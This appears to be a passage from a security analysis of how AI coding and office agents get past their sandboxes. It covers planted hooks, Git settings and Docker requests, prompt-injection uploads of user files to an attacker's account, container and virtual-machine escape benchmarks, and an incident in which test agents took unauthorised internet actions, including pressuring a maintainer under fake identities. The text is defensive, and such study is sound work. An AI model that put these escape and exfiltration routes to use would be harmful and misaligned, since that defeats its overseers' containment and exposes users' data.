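Suppose the supplier sends a folder of scripts and templates along with the invoice, and the user opens the folder in a code editor. The agent's sandbox lets it write only inside that folder. But the editor reads the same folder and runs outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. If a misled agent leaves a file there that the editor treats as a command, the editor will run it.

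Pillar Security, which sells protection for computers running AI agents, looked for weaknesses of this kind in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven findings on 20 July. In almost every case, the agent could leave the sandbox intact and only had to write something that a trusted program outside it would later run, load, scan or treat as safe.

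| Product | What got past the sandbox | Vendor's response |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cursor | A hook that Cursor ran at the end of the agent's turn | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Git settings that the editor's Git extension acted on | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | An altered Python program that the editor's Python extension ran | Fixed |
| Antigravity | A task file that the editor later ran | Accepted as valid, but rated less serious |
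| Codex CLI | A "safe" Git command that could also write files | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | Requests to Docker Desktop, a program that runs containers | Fixed by Cursor only |
| Antigravity | Mac features missing from the sandbox's list of prohibitions | Accepted as valid, but rated less serious |

The first four rows fit the pattern exactly. Code editors have long run some of the files in a project automatically, for example to find the right version of Python or to track changes with Git. This was reasonable when people wrote those files and colleagues reviewed them, but an agent can now write them within seconds of reading a stranger's document.

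Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, explains that Cursor ran the hook because it supported hooks written for Claude Code, so that users could keep their existing automation. Cursor ran these hooks outside the sandbox, without the approval it would normally have required for a command. Cohen thinks developers easily overlook this kind of compatibility feature because they concentrate on protecting their own product's settings. According to the official description, reproduced in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-48124*, a malicious project could also supply the hook itself. The attacker would then not need to mislead the agent.

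The Codex flaw lay partly in the sandbox's exceptions. Codex had a list of commands that it treated as harmless whatever their arguments, and it ran them outside the sandbox without asking. One was a Git command normally used to display information. A misled agent could use it to plant a command that ran when the user next worked with Git.

According to *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026), the team that screened the report for OpenAI could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, so the software has to limit the damage when the model complies. OpenAI accepted the report, rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10, and released a fix four weeks after Pillar reported it.

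Docker Desktop, a different kind of outside helper, runs in the background with wide access to the computer and carries out requests from other programs. The sandboxes restricted what the agents could do themselves, but an agent that could contact Docker could have it do what the sandbox forbade. The remaining Antigravity finding fits the pattern least well. The sandbox allowed everything its developers had not thought to block, so the problem was more a weak policy than a dangerous output from a safe sandbox.

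### Were the vendors right to call some of this minor?

Press accounts disagree about how many of these problems remain. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says three vendors have patched. That would have to include Google, because only three companies make the four products, but the same article says Google did not patch its two Antigravity flaws. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that the Docker problem has been resolved, and Pillar's summary marks it simply as fixed.

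Lisichkin (2026) gives the fuller account in *One Docker socket to rule them all*. Cursor fixed the problem. OpenAI paid for the report but classed it as informational, and the Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk. The seven findings become nine cases if we count the Docker finding once for each product. Cursor fixed all four of its cases, and OpenAI fixed one of its two. Pillar lists no fix for Google's three.

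OpenAI agreed that Codex was not supposed to behave this way. But it said that under its current permission system, Codex blocks connections to programs like Docker unless the user's settings explicitly allow them, so the problem does not affect every session. Cursor's flaw also depended on the setup. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) lists a severity score of 7.7, assigned by GitHub, and says the user needed to have Docker Desktop and another developer tool installed. Lisichkin adds that the agent needed network access, which was off by default.

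Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing planted instructions. Pillar replies that this condition is easy to meet because developers' agents read unfamiliar documentation, code and error reports all day.

Both arguments have merit, but their strength depends on the task. Google's condition is a real obstacle to an attacker when a developer works only on the company's own code. It doesn't protect someone who asks an agent to inspect a suspicious repository, because the hostile content is there from the start. OpenAI's argument holds up better for that user, who can check whether the risky setting is on, though documentation helps only if the user reads it and acts on it.

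Pillar also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells a product that monitors these handoffs. Its demonstrations did no more harm than opening the Mac's calculator, and none of its reports describes a real attack that used the flaws. Cohen and colleagues go too far when they argue that an agent which can write other programs' future inputs was never sandboxed. In Fogel's own demonstration, Codex stopped to ask for approval when the agent tried to download something. A sandbox like that still blocks many direct attacks, and to get around it the attacker needs a particular program outside the sandbox that will act on the right file.

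False information in a file can also do harm, even if nothing in the file runs. If the agent copies the invoice's payment details into a spreadsheet and the accounting software imports it, a false account number could send the user's money to a thief while every program worked normally.

### The Cowork leak

From the start, Claude Cowork's virtual machine blocked outbound connections to nearly all addresses. It had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service because the product could not work without them.

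Besides running the model, that service stores files for anyone with an Anthropic account and an access key. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger showed on the blog Embrace The Red that this let data leave an earlier product, the sandbox where Claude runs code for its chat users. His post, *Claude Pirate*, describes a document that led Claude to save the user's most recent conversation to a file and upload it to Rehberger's account. The network setting was called "Package managers only", so users had little reason to expect that a stranger could receive their files.

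Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour because it considered the issue a matter of model safety and out of scope. Five days later, the company said that this had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope. As a fix, Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

The route was still open when Anthropic released Cowork as a preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same leak in Cowork. The test user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then added a file that looked like reusable instructions for analysing them. Hidden text in the file contained further instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account.

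When the user asked for an analysis, the agent read the file, followed the hidden instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account. The estimate contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers. The egress control let the upload through because its destination, Anthropic's address, was on the control's list. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5, a larger and more resistant model, to leak customer records. Later models resist malicious instructions better, but an attack that succeeds can still exploit a weakness in the network rules.

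Apostol (2026) reported on 16 January, in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. The fix was a proxy that intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and accepts only those carrying the credential issued to that Cowork session. It rejects an attacker's key even though the destination is the same. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix in October.

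Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because Cowork's requests can be identified only there. On Anthropic's servers, a request carrying the attacker's key looks like an ordinary request from the attacker's own software. But hostile code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with a check that runs there, so the fix is much stronger against a misled agent than against an attacker who has also broken the virtual machine's internal protections.

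### Approving an address approves everything behind it

Anthropic had thought of its list of approved addresses as a filter on where data could go. After the leak, it concluded that adding an address is better understood as a "capability grant", because the agent can then use every function available at that address. Allowing Anthropic's service had also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

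The same mistake has affected other companies. Willison has collected several cases in which data left through an address that the product trusted:

| Product | What the vendor had approved | What this also allowed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's service | Uploading files to a stranger's account |
| Superhuman, an email assistant | Images from a Google address | Submitting private emails to a stranger's online form |
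| Antigravity's browser tool | A default list of websites | Sending data to a site that records visits for whoever set up the page |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | Images from an address once used for Salesforce content | Sending data to whoever registered the address after it expired |

In the Salesforce case, the researchers bought the expired address and received the data on their own server. A list that was safe when written can become unsafe without anyone editing it.

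A destination check covers only where a request is going. The function the agent uses, the account it uses and the data it sends can also matter. Cowork's fix added the account check that was missing in that attack, but it doesn't determine whether the user would have wanted a particular file uploaded.

Narrower rules help, but they need careful design. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only exact addresses that came from the user, from a search or from a page the tool had already fetched. This stopped the agent from building an address that contained private data. Researcher Ayush Paul found that the agent could still reveal data by choosing which links to follow on a hostile site. According to Willison, the test site received the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed this gap by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

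Some of that information, like the conversation in Rehberger's test, came from Claude's memory of past conversations. Keeping private files out of a sandbox is therefore not enough if the agent brings the user's history in with it. The agent does not need that history to inspect the invoice.

### Text that later work trusts

Memory can also carry harm into a later session, because text saved from a hostile file may reappear with nothing to mark it as untrusted. The stored guesses in RARE-Bench posed a similar problem.

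Companies have already tried to plant text in this way. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some of these prompts tell the assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Websites hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, according to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*. Aviatrix, a security company, reports that Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days.

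This is good evidence that people want to write to assistants' memories, but weaker evidence that they can do it reliably. Microsoft says the results varied. The text was also meant as advertising, and it arrived through a link the user clicked. Text in a file that a security agent inspects would have to reach the agent's memory by a different route, and the agent would have more reason to suspect it.

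Summaries passed between agents raise a similar concern, though there is less evidence for it. Suppose one agent reads the invoice in a sandbox, and a second agent, which can make payments, receives only the first agent's summary. This protects the second agent from the invoice's exact wording. But if the first agent writes that the supplier has confirmed new bank details, the second may treat this as the first agent's finding when it is only a claim from the invoice.

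Anthropic warns about this under the name "multi-agent trust escalation". An agent that reads untrusted content can protect the others by returning structured facts instead of raw text. The risk is that the main agent trusts those facts more than ordinary tool output because they came from another agent in the same system. Anthropic presents both this and planted text in long-term memory as risks to prepare for, and cites no incident of either.

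Anthropic's staff encountered a small version of this problem. After the internal exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials, people shared the successful prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive marker to the conversation that would help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt. The company does not report that any agent did, but security teams routinely quote hostile text in their records, and agents now read more of those records.

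Fixed fields reduce the risk. If the payments agent can receive only an amount, a date and an account number, there is little room for an instruction. The account number can still be false, so the payments agent also needs to know that the number came from the invoice and that nobody has confirmed it.

### Everything that leaves the invoice's sandbox

Even a simple inspection of the supplier's attachment produces more output than the user sees:

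| What leaves | Who or what receives it | How it could do harm |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The invoice's text and other tool output | The harness, the model and the model's provider | It could mislead the agent, or expose private details to the provider |
| Converted copies, extracted images and scripts | The user's other programs | A program could open or run something hostile |
| Changes to settings or project files | The code editor, Git or another agent | A program could act on them automatically |
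| Payment details saved as data | Accounting software | The software could pay the wrong account |
| Requests to approved addresses | The services at those addresses | They could carry private data to an attacker |
| Requests for an exception | The user or a second model | They could win approval for a harmful command |
| Notes and memories | The agent in later sessions | It could treat the attacker's claims as established facts |
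| A summary | Another agent | The other agent could trust it too much |
| Logs | Security staff and their tools | An agent reading them could follow a quoted instruction |
| The final report | The user and the program that displays it | It could contain a false verdict, a hostile link or an image that leaks data |

In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work that could email its own user without approval. The emails went only to the person entitled to the data, but they could include images stored on outside websites. When the user opened an email, after the agent had finished, the user's program would load those images, which could send private data to an attacker.

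A report can also lead the user to do what the sandbox prevented. If it includes a telephone number taken from the invoice, the user may call the thief to confirm the payment. If it includes a command to "repair" the file, the user may run that command with full rights.

### Why a more distant boundary doesn't solve this

A remote virtual machine protects the laptop better than a local container does, but the same outputs can still leave it. The user may download a converted copy of the invoice, the remote machine may contact approved services, and the user will read the report.

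PromptArmor's attack on Cowork worked even though Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, behind network rules that nothing inside the virtual machine could relax. The attack needed no exception because the rules already allowed the upload. Any file that the agent writes in the shared folder is also immediately available to programs on the host.

A sandbox can protect more if it also contains the programs that use the agent's files. Cohen recommends running hooks under the same sandbox and approval rules as the agent's other commands. Running an editor entirely inside the virtual machine would similarly contain most of what its extensions might run. But this protection lasts only while the files stay inside. A developer eventually wants to use the finished code elsewhere, and whoever moves it out has to decide what to trust.

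Outputs therefore need their own checks, made by something the agent cannot change. Cowork's check on the session credential is one example. For files, Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether the user, the original project or the agent created each one, and requiring explicit approval before a file the agent created can start a program outside the sandbox. This would have interrupted several of the attacks they found. It would not catch a false account number in an ordinary spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet doesn't start a program.

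The checking program can become a target too. If it opens a complicated document to decide whether the document is safe, it faces the same risk that led the user to put the invoice in a sandbox. Simple outputs are much easier to check. A coding agent has to return code, which makes its outputs hard to restrict, but an agent that inspects one invoice could return a short plain-text report and a few labelled fields, with no links, images or converted files. The checking program would then have little to check, though the user would still have to confirm the bank details with the supplier.

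## How strong is the container itself?

The planted files and leaks described so far left the sandbox intact. Hostile code can also attack the sandbox directly. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on what separates the code from the host, which for many agents is only a container.

### What a container separates

The host's kernel gives the processes in a container a restricted view of the computer, with their own files, list of running programs and network connections. The kernel can also limit their memory and processor time, withhold most administrator powers and block some kinds of request.

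If the agent opens the invoice in a document reader inside a container, and the invoice exploits a bug in the reader, the attacker's code runs in the container. It cannot see the user's other documents from there, but it still shares the host's kernel, which it reaches through a fixed set of requests called system calls. Linux has hundreds of them. If the kernel mishandles one, the code may be able to take over the kernel, which also runs the rest of the computer.

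In a virtual machine, the same attack would take over only that machine's own kernel, and the attacker would still have to get past the hypervisor. MITRE notes that a kernel typically has more places to attack than a hypervisor, so specialists generally consider containers the weaker form of isolation.

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac or Windows laptop, programs such as Docker Desktop run them inside a virtual machine. Code that escapes the container must then escape the virtual machine to reach the laptop's files, except those in folders the user has shared with the virtual machine. On a Linux laptop or server, the container is often the only barrier.

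### Two ways to add a barrier

gVisor, which Google developed, is a separate program that answers a container's system calls itself. It needs the host's kernel for some of this work, but it uses a much smaller set of calls. Many kernel flaws are then out of the attacker's reach because gVisor never passes on the request that would trigger them. The disadvantage is that gVisor has to imitate Linux, so some programs run more slowly and a few don't run at all.

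Amazon developed Firecracker to run small virtual machines. An ordinary virtual machine may simulate a display, a sound card, USB ports and other hardware, and hostile code inside it can attack the software that simulates them. Firecracker leaves out nearly all of these devices, so hostile code has less to attack and the machine starts quickly.

| Isolation | What answers the program's system calls | What an attacker usually has to defeat | Main cost |
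| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel or the container software | Little |
| gVisor | A separate program | gVisor, then the host's kernel through fewer calls | Slower file and network access, and some incompatibility |
| Small virtual machine | Its own kernel | A hypervisor with very few simulated devices | More memory and more setup |
| Ordinary virtual machine | Its own kernel | A hypervisor with many simulated devices | More memory and a slower start |

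Large hosting providers typically use gVisor or small virtual machines, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). Much open-source agent software and many tools on developers' own computers use standard Docker containers because these are fast and compatible.

According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that a standard container is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. It recommends hypervisor isolation as a "bare minimum", with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary network access and privileges. NVIDIA similarly advises developers to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.

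The NCSC published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the NCSC's scale for isolating an agent's computing, which runs from no separation to dedicated hardware. The NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in their own sandboxes, so it advises organisations to use several layers of isolation and check the settings regularly.

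### Testing whether agents can escape

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can break out of containers. Each test places a container inside a virtual machine. The model can run commands in the container, and it succeeds if it reads a protected file in the virtual machine but outside the container. If it escapes, the virtual machine still separates it from the researchers' own systems.

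The researchers built a known weakness into each of the benchmark's 18 tasks. Some weaknesses are careless settings, such as giving the container nearly all of the host's administrator powers. Others are old flaws in the kernel or in container software. An expert rated the tasks' difficulty from level 1, which a security professional should solve in under ten minutes, to level 5, which should take one or two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed.

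Each model had 90 trials, five per task. In the first round, GPT-5 succeeded in about half of its trials, including all of those at the two easiest levels and about 40% at level 3. According to the paper's main text, no model succeeded at level 4 or 5, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* also states that no model solved the hardest tasks. But the detailed results list two successes by Claude Opus 4.5, both on the same level 5 task. The paper describes an unintended shortcut that Opus 4.5 found on that task, which may explain why the main text omits these successes.

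The researchers soon tested newer models and gave them up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per trial, compared with 2.5 million in the first round. This table shows the share of trials that succeeded, leaving out those that technical errors interrupted:

| Level | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
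| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 41% | 41% | 69% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 0% | 14% | 33% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | 49% | 52% | 66% | 64% | 84% |

The paper gives Opus 4.5 an overall score of 49% in one place and 56% in another. The two figures seem to measure different things. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 of its 90 planned trials (49%, or 52% excluding interrupted trials) and solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once (56%). The paper describes the 56% as a share of "samples", its word for trials, but the figure matches only the share of tasks solved.

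Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Some of the improvement probably came from the larger token limit, because success in the first round rose steadily as models used more tokens. But the model mattered too, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did clearly worse with the same limit.

Many first-round trials also cost only about a dollar, so an attacker who could repeat them would care more about whether a model ever succeeds than about its average success rate.

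### When the agent breaks its own sandbox

In the second round, many failed trials ended when the agent crashed its own sandbox while trying to exploit it and could no longer run commands. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 54 of the 93 failures by the other three models tested. Mythos Preview's 84% may therefore understate its ability, since it never failed to escape a sandbox that kept working.

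In about a quarter of the crashes, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on the kernel. The container shared the virtual machine's kernel, so a failed attack could crash everything that depended on it. If the container had been running directly on a Linux laptop, the laptop would probably have crashed.

Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failed attacks because a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent. That makes sense for a monitored server, but a laptop user whose container freezes might restart it and tell the agent to carry on, which would give an attacker another try.

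### What the scores measure

SandboxEscapeBench measures models' ability to escape under conditions that favour it. The researchers told the models to escape and said the models were helping an ethical security company that permitted anything necessary. Each container had a planted weakness, and in most tasks the model had administrator rights inside it. Nobody was watching for attacks or trying to stop them. The scores therefore don't show how likely an agent is to escape from a patched and defended system, or to try without being told.

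These results also partly reflect how willing each model was to try. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of trials, far fewer than the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens. It sometimes asked for proof of authorisation. The Claude models almost never refused.

In other respects, the test may underestimate what agents can do. The models could not search the web or remember earlier attempts, and the tasks covered only flaws that were already public. Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness was present roughly doubled its success rate on hard tasks, though the same hint made little difference to GPT-5 in longer trials.

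AISI reports that every successful escape in the first round used a previously disclosed weakness, so careful settings and up-to-date software should have blocked those routes. A later test supports this. *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored Help Net Security article by a researcher at the company Escape, reports that agents escaped from badly configured containers but never from hardened ones, with or without gVisor. The result may not hold for agents and attacks that the company didn't test.

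A sandbox is also hard to configure securely. While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four escape routes they had not meant to leave open. Two relied on default login details for the virtual machine, and the other two used kernel flaws that the researchers had overlooked or had intended for different tasks. Developers who don't specialize in sandboxing are likely to leave similar gaps.

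This matters especially for an agent that starts its own container, because it also sets the container's options. When a tool fails inside a container, a quick fix is often to give the container more privileges or access to more of the host. The tasks at the benchmark's two easiest levels all involve mistakes of this kind, and GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview escaped in every completed trial at those levels. An agent could therefore weaken its own sandbox just by trying to do its work, before any attacker had influenced it.

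### The invoice's exploit or the agent's skill

Code from the invoice could escape a container in two quite different ways.

The invoice may contain an exploit that its author prepared in advance. The agent's skill then doesn't matter, because opening the file with a vulnerable reader in the same container is equally dangerous whether a weak model, a strong model or a person does it. SandboxEscapeBench provides almost no information about this risk.

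The attacker's exploit has to work on a computer the attacker has never seen. It would normally need one flaw in the document reader and another in the container or kernel, both in versions the user runs. Few fraudsters would use an unknown kernel flaw on a fake invoice, because such flaws are valuable and a failed attempt might reveal them. Known flaws are much easier to use once someone has published a working exploit, so prompt updates protect well against this kind of attack.

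Alternatively, instructions in the invoice may take over the agent. The invoice's author then doesn't need to know how the sandbox works, because the agent can examine it, try an escape and adjust if that fails. SandboxEscapeBench helps to measure this danger. The danger applies mainly when the agent itself is confined, since an agent that already has a shell on the laptop has nothing to escape from.

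A container adds protection only to the extent that it can stop a taken-over agent from escaping. If a hostile file takes over the agent once in 1,000 attempts, and a badly configured container always lets a taken-over agent escape, the chance of an escape is still one in 1,000, so the container has added no protection. If a strict and fully patched container let a taken-over agent escape only once in 100 attempts, the chance would fall to one in 100,000. The one in 100 is an invented figure, and a model that obeys one planted instruction might still refuse to attack its sandbox.

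A user might not notice an escape in time, because most of the successful first-round escapes took fewer than 25 messages, counting both the agent's commands and the replies.

### How often the boundary needs repair

Even a well-configured container depends on software that needs regular fixes. One example is runc, which Docker and many other tools use to create and start containers. In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three high-severity flaws in runc, each of which could let an attacker escape by interfering with how runc sets up a container.

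The repair took several weeks to reach everyone:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| :- | :- |
| 16 October | The runc project sent the advisory to its security mailing list |
| 4 November | Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, released fixes |
| 5 November | Sarai published the advisory more widely |
| 19 November | AlmaLinux, another version of Linux, released its fixes |
| 24 November | Ubuntu released a second update because the first had caused new problems |

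According to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025), one of the flaws existed because the fix for a 2019 flaw was incomplete. The November fixes came with a new version of runc, which caused the later problems (Ubuntu, *USN-7851-2*, 2025). These problems give administrators a reason to test security updates before installing them, but waiting also gives attackers time to study the published flaw.

AlmaLinux's *[ALSA-2025:20957] Important* (2025) describes one of the three as an escape made possible by a malicious configuration. That is a particular concern when an agent inspects a code repository, because many repositories include settings for starting their own containers. An agent that uses those settings lets the repository's author help configure the sandbox.

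SandboxEscapeBench includes earlier runc escapes from 2019 and 2024, and kernel flaws from 2016, 2017 and 2022. The ChatMate attack on Microsoft's Copilot used another container escape in 2026. These examples do not measure how often attackers succeed, but they show that a container that was safe last year may not be safe today. Updating runc does not fix flaws in the kernel, which needs its own updates and usually a restart.

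An agent that runs its own sandbox can start a fresh container for every file, but each one still uses the host's existing kernel and copy of runc. If the user has postponed updates for two months, a new container is still exposed to the flaws those updates would have fixed.

### How far a virtual machine helps

A virtual machine adds another barrier, but a capable agent may be able to break that too. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test of GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model for security work. A tester at the company told the model to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally uses as a sandbox on his Linux computer.

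The model escaped three times. The first time, it used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel, part of which acts as the hypervisor in this design. After the tester installed every available update, the model used public flaws that either had fixes that hadn't reached his version of Linux or that nobody had classified as security problems. Finally, he rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code, and the model found several previously unknown flaws and escaped again. It worked for hours without help and changed course when an approach failed.

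Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) highlights the tester's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine has too much attack surface to contain such an agent, and that even a simulated display adds to it. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but still had weaknesses.

This was one tester's experience with a specialised model that had permission to attack and plenty of time, so it is weak evidence of how often a hijacked office assistant would break out of a virtual machine. It does show that installing every update is not always enough to prevent an escape. The first-round results from SandboxEscapeBench could not show this because they involved only known flaws.

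The NCSC's advice still holds up because the NCSC treats a hypervisor as the minimum and asks for further layers. AISI also varies its isolation, with containers available for ordinary agent tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. Inspecting a suspicious invoice is high-risk, so it belongs in a virtual machine. The inspection doesn't need a display, sound or USB ports, so a small virtual machine without them is enough and gives hostile code much less to attack.

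## Does isolation enforced from outside do better?

A virtual machine protects a laptop only while the machine is running, and only if nothing can run a command outside it. When isolation is enforced from outside, neither the agent nor its harness decides whether to use the virtual machine or whether a command can run outside it. This works better against an agent that an attacker has taken over, because the agent can't request an exception. But the protection depends on rules that somebody else writes, and in 2026 several well-resourced organisations got those rules wrong.

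### Two designs from one company

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it isolates Claude in three products. Claude Code largely runs its own sandbox, while claude.ai and Cowork rely on boundaries outside the agent's control.

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, can run the code it writes in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session, and the code cannot reach the user's computer. If a user uploaded the suspicious invoice and it exploited the tool that opened it, the attacker's code would run in a container with little to steal. If that code escaped, it would threaten Anthropic and perhaps its other customers. Anthropic says it designed the isolation to prevent this, and that most of the work before launch was traditional security work, such as configuring networks and controlling how internal services identify each other.

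The drawback is that Claude can work only with what the user gives it. The service can also call connectors to outside accounts, and the container does not limit what a misled model does through them. The ChatMate attack on Copilot was dangerous mainly because Copilot could reach the victim's email and files without going through its sandbox.

Cowork works on files on the user's own computer. Anthropic chose not to reuse Claude Code's sandbox for it because that sandbox sometimes asks the user to approve an exception. Office workers shouldn't have to judge whether a shell command is safe, as programmers often can. Anthropic concluded that when typical users cannot judge an exception, administrators should set a boundary that is always on and allows no exceptions.

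The first version of Cowork therefore ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine described earlier, and no process outside it could grant an exception. The virtual machine used the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. It received a token for that session instead of the user's own credentials. The token had limited rights and could be revoked separately.

Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two work from outside its kernel, so they would keep working even if hostile code gained full control inside. The other four depend on that kernel, so they restrict a misled agent but not an exploit that takes over the kernel.

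Cowork can also share a folder as read-only, with full write access, or with permission to write but not delete. Read-only sharing would prevent the agent from leaving a file there for the code editor to run, but the agent could still leak the folder's contents, because that only requires reading them.

### Why the agent loop moved out

Anthropic later moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still answer the user and help fix the fault when the machine failed to start. Anthropic says this reduced security only slightly, but the answers to the three questions about control are more mixed.

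The policy for code has not changed. The user or an administrator still chooses the shared folders, and the virtual machine still limits access to files and the network. The loop now depends on other controls. Anthropic sends Cowork's tool calls through proxies that apply file and network rules, but there is no longer a boundary around the whole agent.

Startup has changed more. In the first version, the agent could not run until the virtual machine was running, so a failed start was inconvenient but safe. Now the agent can run without the virtual machine. Code execution should be unavailable when the machine fails to start, but a misled agent could still suggest a harmful repair, which the user would carry out with full permissions.

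Anthropic describes no way for the loop to run Claude's code on the host, so the agent still lacks the option that Claude Code offers. However, Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, because they were hard to audit inside it, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed to work with databases or other programs on the host. Each server is in effect a standing exception to the isolation, granted by the user or administrator who enables it, and a misled model can try to use it for the attacker.

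The move also has a security benefit that Anthropic does not mention. In the first version, the harness ran inside the virtual machine, so an exploit that took over the machine could have altered the message list or the final report. With the loop on the host, an exploit can still falsify the output of tools inside the virtual machine, but it must escape the machine to alter the harness. The newer design may therefore be safer when an invoice contains an exploit, though the older one may be safer when it contains instructions to the agent. Anthropic's argument is convincing for a user with no local connectors, but it weakens with each powerful connector the user adds.

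### What the phishing exercise showed

Anthropic's best evidence for limits enforced from outside the agent is a February 2026 phishing exercise. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that led Claude to send out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so Claude's model-level defences had nothing to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

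Limits on file and network access do not depend on recognising the attack, and either one would have been enough to stop it here. Claude's training gave almost no protection against this prompt, though the result does not show how often phishing works in general, because all 25 runs used the same prompt.

The exercise supports strict limits, whoever enforces them. Claude Code's own sandbox starts with no approved addresses, so it might also have stopped the upload. Anthropic does not say whether the sandbox was on. If it had blocked the upload, Claude might have asked to run the command outside the sandbox, and the employee who had just trusted the researcher's email could have been the one to decide.

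In Cowork's original design, the credentials file would not have been in the virtual machine, and Claude could not have asked for it to be added. An attacker could still have persuaded the employee to share the wrong folder. Administrators of company accounts can reduce this risk by restricting which folders users may share. External enforcement is most useful here when neither the agent nor the deceived user controls it.

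### Mature software and new blind spots

Anthropic found that the established parts of its isolation, including the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that filters system calls), had been dependable across its products. But a proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed, allowing Cowork's files to be sent to an attacker's account. The company advises others to be wary of custom components, because attackers have had years to test the mature ones.

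That advice is sensible, but a mature proxy with the same list of approved addresses would also have let the files through. Even with established software, the developer still has to decide what to allow.

Mature components also fail. Recent examples include the runc flaws and the virtual machine escapes reported by Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's own testing found weaknesses even in hardened virtual machines. Anthropic's experience is good evidence that custom code deserves the most scrutiny, but it is weaker evidence that mature components are safe.

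Cowork's virtual machine had another disadvantage that surprised Anthropic. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their laptops to watch programs for signs of an attack. That software detects the virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect what runs inside it. If code from the invoice ran there, the company's security team might see nothing unusual.

Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. Security software can normally watch a command in Claude Code's sandbox as it runs, because the command is still an ordinary process on the laptop. A company that moves its agents into virtual machines therefore isolates them more strongly but is less able to notice when something goes wrong.

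### Internet access, by choice and by mistake

An agent can also do harm from inside a virtual machine that works as intended. In July 2026, UK AISI gave seven models a security challenge in a simulated network and ran it 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse.

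In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

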